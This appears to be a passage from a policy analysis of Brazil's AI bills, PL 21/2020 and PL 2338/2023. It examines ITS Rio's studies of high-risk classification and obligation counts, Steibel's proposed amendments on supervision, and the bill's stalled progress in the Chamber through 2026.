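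The contextual transparency proposed in the submission would also have gone beyond the bill. A Metro engineer needs to know how often the software misses a crack, while someone refused a loan needs to know what counted against her, and PL 21/2020 gave neither person this information.

Mattiuzzo's main reservation was that all this depends on capable authorities. She supported the instruments, but said that they require constant dialogue between companies and a public body with the technical skill and power to conduct it. She warned that without effective enforcement, the commission would put great effort into a regulation that would probably achieve little. Companies in a sandbox have to believe that someone will stop a trial if it goes wrong, and someone must be able to act on what an impact report finds.

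Earlier that day, Aranha had raised a related problem. Only about ten sectors of the Brazilian economy had regulatory agencies, she said, and most consumer relations fell outside them. The central bank, whose approach Magrani praised, regulates his members, but an online clothes shop that uses AI to profile its customers has no comparable agency. Aranha's count leaves out authorities that work across sectors, such as the competition authority Cade, which another speaker suggested could deal with price collusion by algorithm. Still, her point is a serious objection to relying on Article 8, which left sectoral bodies to apply the law, and joint sandboxes would not solve the problem in sectors without a regulator.

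ITS Rio proposed many instruments and many supervisors, with the CGI and the Marco Civil da Internet as successful Brazilian models. Two members of the commission had already given reasons for caution about such models at the May hearing. Clara Iglesias Keller noted that councils in Brazilian public administration traditionally advise on policy rather than carry it out, so she questioned how useful one would be as the central body for AI. Fabricio da Mota Alves admired the Marco Civil but called its sanctions system flawed, because the law lists penalties without clearly naming the body that should apply them. The courts had stepped in, and the executive had never settled whether it could do the same. ITS Rio's submission did not specify who would penalise a company that broke the AI law.

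## The Senate's replacement bill and ITS Rio's response to it

The commission of jurists wrote a complete new draft law instead of amending the Chamber's text, and delivered it in December 2022. Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, introduced the draft as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023) records that on 16 August 2023 the Senate ordered that the new bill be processed jointly with PL 21/2020 and other AI bills, so one committee would report on all of them together.

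The committee's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, revised the text several times in 2024. He made the most disputed changes on 28 November, less than two weeks before the final vote. According to Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, he retreated from stricter duties for high-risk activities. At the request of the National Confederation of Industries, he also removed worker protections, including provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in preparing impact reports.

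On 5 December 2024 the committee approved Gomes's version and recommended that the Senate declare the other bills *prejudicados*, or made moot by the vote on another bill. On 10 December the full Senate approved the version, declared the other bills moot, and sent PL 21/2020 to the archive with six others. So the senators neither amended the Chamber's bill nor rejected it on its merits. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) calls the vote for PL 2338/2023 unanimous, but the Senate's record names four senators who voted against it.

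The Senate sent its bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, and a special committee began work on it in May. Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) names Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur and Luísa Canziani as chair. Canziani had written the text that the Senate had just archived.

### The two bills compared

PL 2338/2023 is much longer than PL 21/2020 and includes fines for companies that break it. FairNow's *What is Brazil AI Bill 2338/2023?* puts the maximum fine at R$50 million (about US$8 million) or 2% of annual revenue.

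| | PL 21/2020 | PL 2338/2023, as the Senate passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Systems that can learn, with an open list of techniques | Machine-based systems that infer how to produce outputs, with no list |
| Risk tiers | None; regulators weigh concrete risk | Prohibited, high-risk and everything else |
| Rights | To know that one is dealing with AI, who operates it and, for considerable risks, its general criteria | Information for people affected; for high-risk systems, also explanation, challenge and human review |
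| Liability | Based on fault, except towards consumers and for public bodies | Consumer law for consumers, the Civil Code and special laws for others; judges can shift the burden of proof |
| Authority | Sectoral regulators only | Sectoral regulators and a coordinating authority, which also covers sectors that have no regulator |
| Penalties | None | Fines and other sanctions |

If her case counted as high-risk, the woman whose bank refused her a loan after its AI system confused two records could demand an explanation, challenge the refusal and ask for a person to review it. The thirteen high-risk categories that ITS Rio found in the Senate's June 2024 text include eligibility for essential services but have no separate entry for credit, so someone would have to decide whether a loan is an essential service.

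The change in compensation rules matters more to people who are not consumers. Under PL 21/2020, a job applicant wrongly rejected by a screening system would have had to prove fault. The new bill applies the Civil Code, which already imposes liability without fault for some inherently risky activities. The applicant could also ask the judge to shift the burden of proof to the company, which addresses much of the jurists' objection that victims cannot reconstruct what happened inside the system.

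The bills also differ on copyright. PL 21/2020 allowed developers to train AI on protected works within limits, whereas PL 2338/2023 would require them to pay rights holders (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*).

### What became of the 2022 requests

The jurists' draft came closest to the list of techniques Steibel wanted. Its definition mentioned machine learning and approaches based on logic and knowledge representation, but the Senate's final version dropped the reference.

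The replacement bill does sort AI uses into tiers of risk, as Steibel had wanted. It prohibits some uses, such as illegitimate or disproportionate social scoring by government, and attaches extra duties to those it classes as high-risk. The high-risk uses include biometric identification, which Steibel had also put in that tier in 2022. He had wanted the lowest tier to contain uses that the state would actively promote, but the bill instead has a residual category, which merges Europe's limited-risk tier, where transparency duties apply, with its minimal-risk tier. A farm's soil monitor would fall into the residual category because nothing in the bill makes it high-risk, but the general duties would still apply to it.

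ITS Rio had also asked for a law that covered a system's whole life cycle. The bill partly does this, since its criteria for impact assessments must take account of the life cycle of high-risk systems. It also provides for regulatory sandboxes, but the national data protection authority (ANPD) started one for AI without waiting for the bill to pass. According to TozziniFreire, the ANPD chose three companies for the sandbox, and its first cycle began on 18 March 2026. One company manages railways in real time, one makes a medical AI tool, and the third works on the security of autonomous agents. ITS Rio had recommended joint sandboxes for products like the medical tool.

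The bill goes furthest in meeting the request for coordination among regulators. It creates a National Artificial Intelligence System (SIA), in which a central authority and the sectoral regulators work together, with none subordinate to another. The authority must formally cooperate with the sectoral regulators when it sets the conditions for exercising the rights in the bill. Steibel was not satisfied with this arrangement and made it the main subject of his 2025 testimony.

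### How many Brazilian systems are high-risk?

In 2022 ITS Rio thought that a risk scale like Europe's might be the best way to combine rights with innovation. Two years later it warned that the Senate was following Europe too rigidly. ITS Rio's *100 IA* is undated, but it must be from the last months of 2024, because it cites a report from that September and treats the bill as still before the Senate. It compares 110 uses of AI in Brazil with the high-risk categories in Gomes's text of 7 June 2024.

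The institute rated 38 of the 110 cases, or 35%, as potentially high-risk. It compared this with a study by the German company appliedAI, which had rated 18% of a sample of more than a hundred European systems as high-risk, and with the European Commission's estimate of 10%. Seventeen of the 38 Brazilian cases were in health, five in education and four in the administration of justice. Five of the bill's thirteen categories, including critical infrastructure and autonomous vehicles, had no cases. ITS Rio concluded from this that the categories did not reflect the Brazilian market and that the bill might put a heavy burden on a third of it.

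The sample cannot support much of that. ITS Rio found its cases by asking different sectors, with help from an AI industry association, and by searching the Brazilian press. It then searched specifically in health, agribusiness, education and finance. The first three made up 83% of the sample, as one would expect from that targeted search. The European sample came from business functions, led by marketing and sales, customer service and human resources. A cancer-treatment system is more likely to be high-risk than a marketing tool in either jurisdiction, so the gap between 35% and 18% may reflect the samples as much as the laws. ITS Rio acknowledges that its sample is not proportional to the Brazilian market, but still relies on the comparison in its conclusion.

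The study is more useful on the wording of the bill. For health, the text covered applications that "assist" diagnoses and medical procedures where there is a relevant risk to someone's physical or mental integrity. ITS Rio describes one system that calculates the radiation dose for a cancer patient and another that helps doctors keep up with the scientific literature. It argues that both could count as assistance despite their very different risks. The relevant-risk condition would probably separate these two fairly easily, but cases in education are harder. The bill also covered the assessment and monitoring of students, and a program that adapts exercises to each pupil has to monitor that pupil, so the school or supplier could not be sure which duties applied.

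ITS Rio also complained that the text never mentions agribusiness, although a quarter of ITS Rio's sample came from that sector. The omission helps farmers, since it leaves their systems in the residual tier. ITS Rio wanted more flexibility by sector and cited Britain, where the medical regulator lets AI devices onto the market under supervision and uses the evidence to decide their level of risk. This approach could correct a bad classification sooner than amending a statute would, but it needs a regulator with enough staff, a reservation Mattiuzzo had about all such instruments in 2022.

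### Sixty-eight obligations

ITS Rio's *Análise da relação entre o Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, published on 26 June 2025, examined the 37 "immediate impact" actions in the national AI plan (PBIA) that the executive published in 2024. The paper relied on an earlier count in which ITS Rio found 68 obligations in PL 2338/2023 and 43 in the EU AI Act.

Of the 68 obligations, 14 apply to any use of AI, 31 to high-risk uses, 9 to generative AI and 14 to the public sector. ITS Rio assigned each government project to the groups that fitted it and added up the obligations. It classed 20 of the 37 projects as high-risk. Fourteen of these could face up to 59 obligations, and the other six up to 68 because they also use generative AI. One of the six would transcribe remote consultations in the public health system, the SUS. At the low end, a 3D camera that estimates the weight of cattle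 would face 14.

ITS Rio says these figures are upper limits. They combine the duties of developers, distributors and those who put a system to use, so no single body would necessarily have to meet all 68. ITS Rio also chose the stricter reading where a classification was uncertain. Even so, some of its ratings look odd. It counted quality control of food purchases for school meals as high-risk, but not a health project called "Retina sem AnomalIAs", whose name suggests it looks for eye disease.

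A count also treats a one-line notice and a full impact assessment as equal. ITS Rio found 28 duties specific to high-risk systems in the June 2024 text and 31 in the version the Senate passed, even though, according to Data Privacy Brasil, Gomes had softened the high-risk rules in between. Either the softening was smaller than its critics feared, or the number of duties is a poor measure of how demanding they are. The comparison with Europe's 43 duties has the same weakness.

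ITS Rio concluded that the legislature and the executive were on contradictory paths, one slowing AI down and the other trying to speed it up. It calls the obligations "brakes" throughout, which assumes part of what it needs to show. One system in the plan, for example, predicts which pupils will drop out, on a budget of R$500,000 a year. Some 500,000 teenagers leave upper secondary school annually, so accurate predictions could do a lot of good, but inaccurate ones could mark a child as a likely failure or send help to the wrong school. An assessment before the system reaches classrooms would slow it down, but the system might not be worth having without one.

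The institute's point about money is harder to answer, because the plan includes nothing for the cost of complying with the bill. An assessment could take a noticeable share of the budget of a project with R$500,000 a year. Public bodies would also have up to 14 duties that a private company doing the same work would not, and 33 of the 37 projects are for the public sector. There are good reasons to ask more of the state, since people cannot switch to another provider, but somebody has to pay for the extra duties. ITS Rio was right to raise this before the law took effect, though it did not estimate the cost.

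### Steibel returns to Congress

Steibel appeared at the Chamber special committee's hearing on AI governance on 6 August 2025. His slides include his ITS Rio address and a link to a report by the institute on the bill. In them, he identifies three problems (fragmented supervision, the residual regulator and market concentration) and proposes an amendment for each.

The slides show how supervision became more complicated. In the jurists' draft, one competent authority was the central body for applying the law. In the version before the Chamber, sectoral regulators decide the technical aspects of high-risk systems in their fields. The authority sets the criteria for impact assessments, following guidelines from a cooperation council. The authority and the other members of the SIA decide together when the duties for general-purpose AI models can be simplified or waived. A hospital that built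 a diagnostic assistant on such a model might need to follow all three sets of decisions.

Steibel proposed a new paragraph in Article 1 under which the sectoral authority's rules would prevail within its legal powers. The hospital would then know whose rules to follow if the health regulator and the central authority disagreed. The bill already gives sectoral rules this priority on some matters, and his amendment would extend it to the whole law. It would not resolve cases where two sectoral regulators both have a claim to jurisdiction, and people's protection would depend on how demanding their sector's regulator is.

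His second amendment concerned Article 47, which makes the central authority the residual regulator, with full power to write rules, supervise and punish in any economic activity that has no regulator of its own. "Residual" is misleading because, as Aranha had pointed out in 2022, few sectors have their own regulator. Retail has none, and it is the largest sector in Steibel's table of the largest Brazilian companies, with revenue of R$374 billion, compared with R$122 billion for information technology and telecommunications.

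Steibel wanted to add that the authority would act "within the scope of its attributions". The effect of this phrase would depend heavily on how courts read it. If the authority is the ANPD, its existing attributions concern personal data, and a supermarket's warehouse robot can injure someone without processing any. If courts read the phrase narrowly, nobody would supervise that robot under the AI law, leaving the gap that Article 47 was meant to fill. The phrase would have little effect if Congress gave the ANPD wider powers over AI.

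To address market concentration, he proposed exempting four kinds of AI: those that have just left a university, those that have just started in a start-up, those whose risks are limited and already regulated, and those with low, residual risk. The worry is that uniform duties may protect a large bank from competition, because it can spread the cost of a compliance department over millions of customers and a new company cannot.

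The last two exemptions are based on risk and fit what Steibel had argued since 2022. The case for the first two, which depend on where a system comes from, is much weaker. He put them in Article 1, which sets the limits of the whole law, so a start-up selling software that decides which patients a hospital sees first would escape the high-risk duties and perhaps even the prohibitions. Aranha's objection to leniency about risk applies here too. Outside help with the paperwork, as Campos had suggested in 2022, would deal with the cost without removing the protection.

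One slide also shows the figure 90%, apparently for low-risk uses. This is consistent with the European Commission's estimate that a tenth of systems are high-risk, but hard to reconcile with the 35% in ITS Rio's own study. If nine in ten systems are low-risk, the bill's heaviest duties would apply to far fewer companies than the institute had warned.

### Who spoke for the institute, and the reply to it

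Other people from ITS Rio took part in the debate. Ronaldo Lemos, listed as its director, appeared at a Senate hearing on self-regulation on 4 September 2024. Sérgio Branco, a co-founder and director, was listed for a hearing about the bill's effects on the media on 3 August 2026, according to Senado Federal's *Resultado da 12ª Reunião da CCS* (2026).

Souza spoke at a Senate hearing on the central aspects of AI regulation. According to the Senado Federal's transcript, the agenda included liability, risk-based rules and human supervision. Because he spoke as a consultant to Abranet, an internet industry association, his remarks there should not count as ITS Rio's position.

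Data Privacy Brasil, Bruno Bioni, Laura Schertel Mendes and Almeida all responded to the charge that the bill would hold back innovation. They argue that the bill's duties depend on a system's risk, so most of the burden falls on systems that can do serious harm, and innovation need not slow down. Bioni and Mendes were defending a bill that grew out of their own work on the commission of jurists.

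ITS Rio's figures partly support the argument that the bill's duties are proportionate to risk. The cattle camera has 14 possible obligations and the medical transcription system has 68, a difference that a risk-based law should produce. The argument is weaker for systems near the high-risk boundary. A company that cannot tell whether its tutoring program is high-risk may prepare for the heavier duties to be safe, or drop the product. The institute's criticism still holds on this point, because clearer categories would help such a company more than a general assurance that duties are proportionate.

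### Still waiting in the Chamber

The special committee held twelve public hearings between May and September 2025. Rodrigues, Nóvoa and Mendonça (2025) found in *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* that 33% of the outside speakers came from companies, 28% from government and 22% from civil society. The hearings left basic choices open, including how to define AI, how to grade risks and whether to create a new regulator or strengthen the ANPD and the telecommunications agency, Anatel. In December 2025 the government sent Congress a complementary bill to establish the SIA and formally make the ANPD its coordinator.

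That month a coalition of civil society groups asked Ribeiro to publish his report and allow time to study it (Transparência Brasil, *Open letter*, 2025). ITS Rio had made a similar complaint about the Senate, whose working group accepted contributions without publishing them.

The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, agreed with Ribeiro to hold a floor vote on 27 May 2026, but it did not take place. In June Motta said that the text was still unfinished and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). He had reason to consult the senators because the Senate has the final say on this bill, a power the Chamber had tried to secure for itself in 2021. By July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*).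 The bill was still in the Chamber in early November.

Meanwhile, sectoral bodies have written their own rules. Since April 2025, Anatel has required telecommunications companies to follow eight principles when they use AI, including non-discrimination and explainability. A Federal Council of Medicine resolution, in force since August 2026, leaves final decisions to doctors and forbids AI systems from giving diagnoses directly to patients. Brazil has passed neither bill, but it now has something close to the arrangement in PL 21/2020, including the lack of coverage for businesses without a sectoral regulator.
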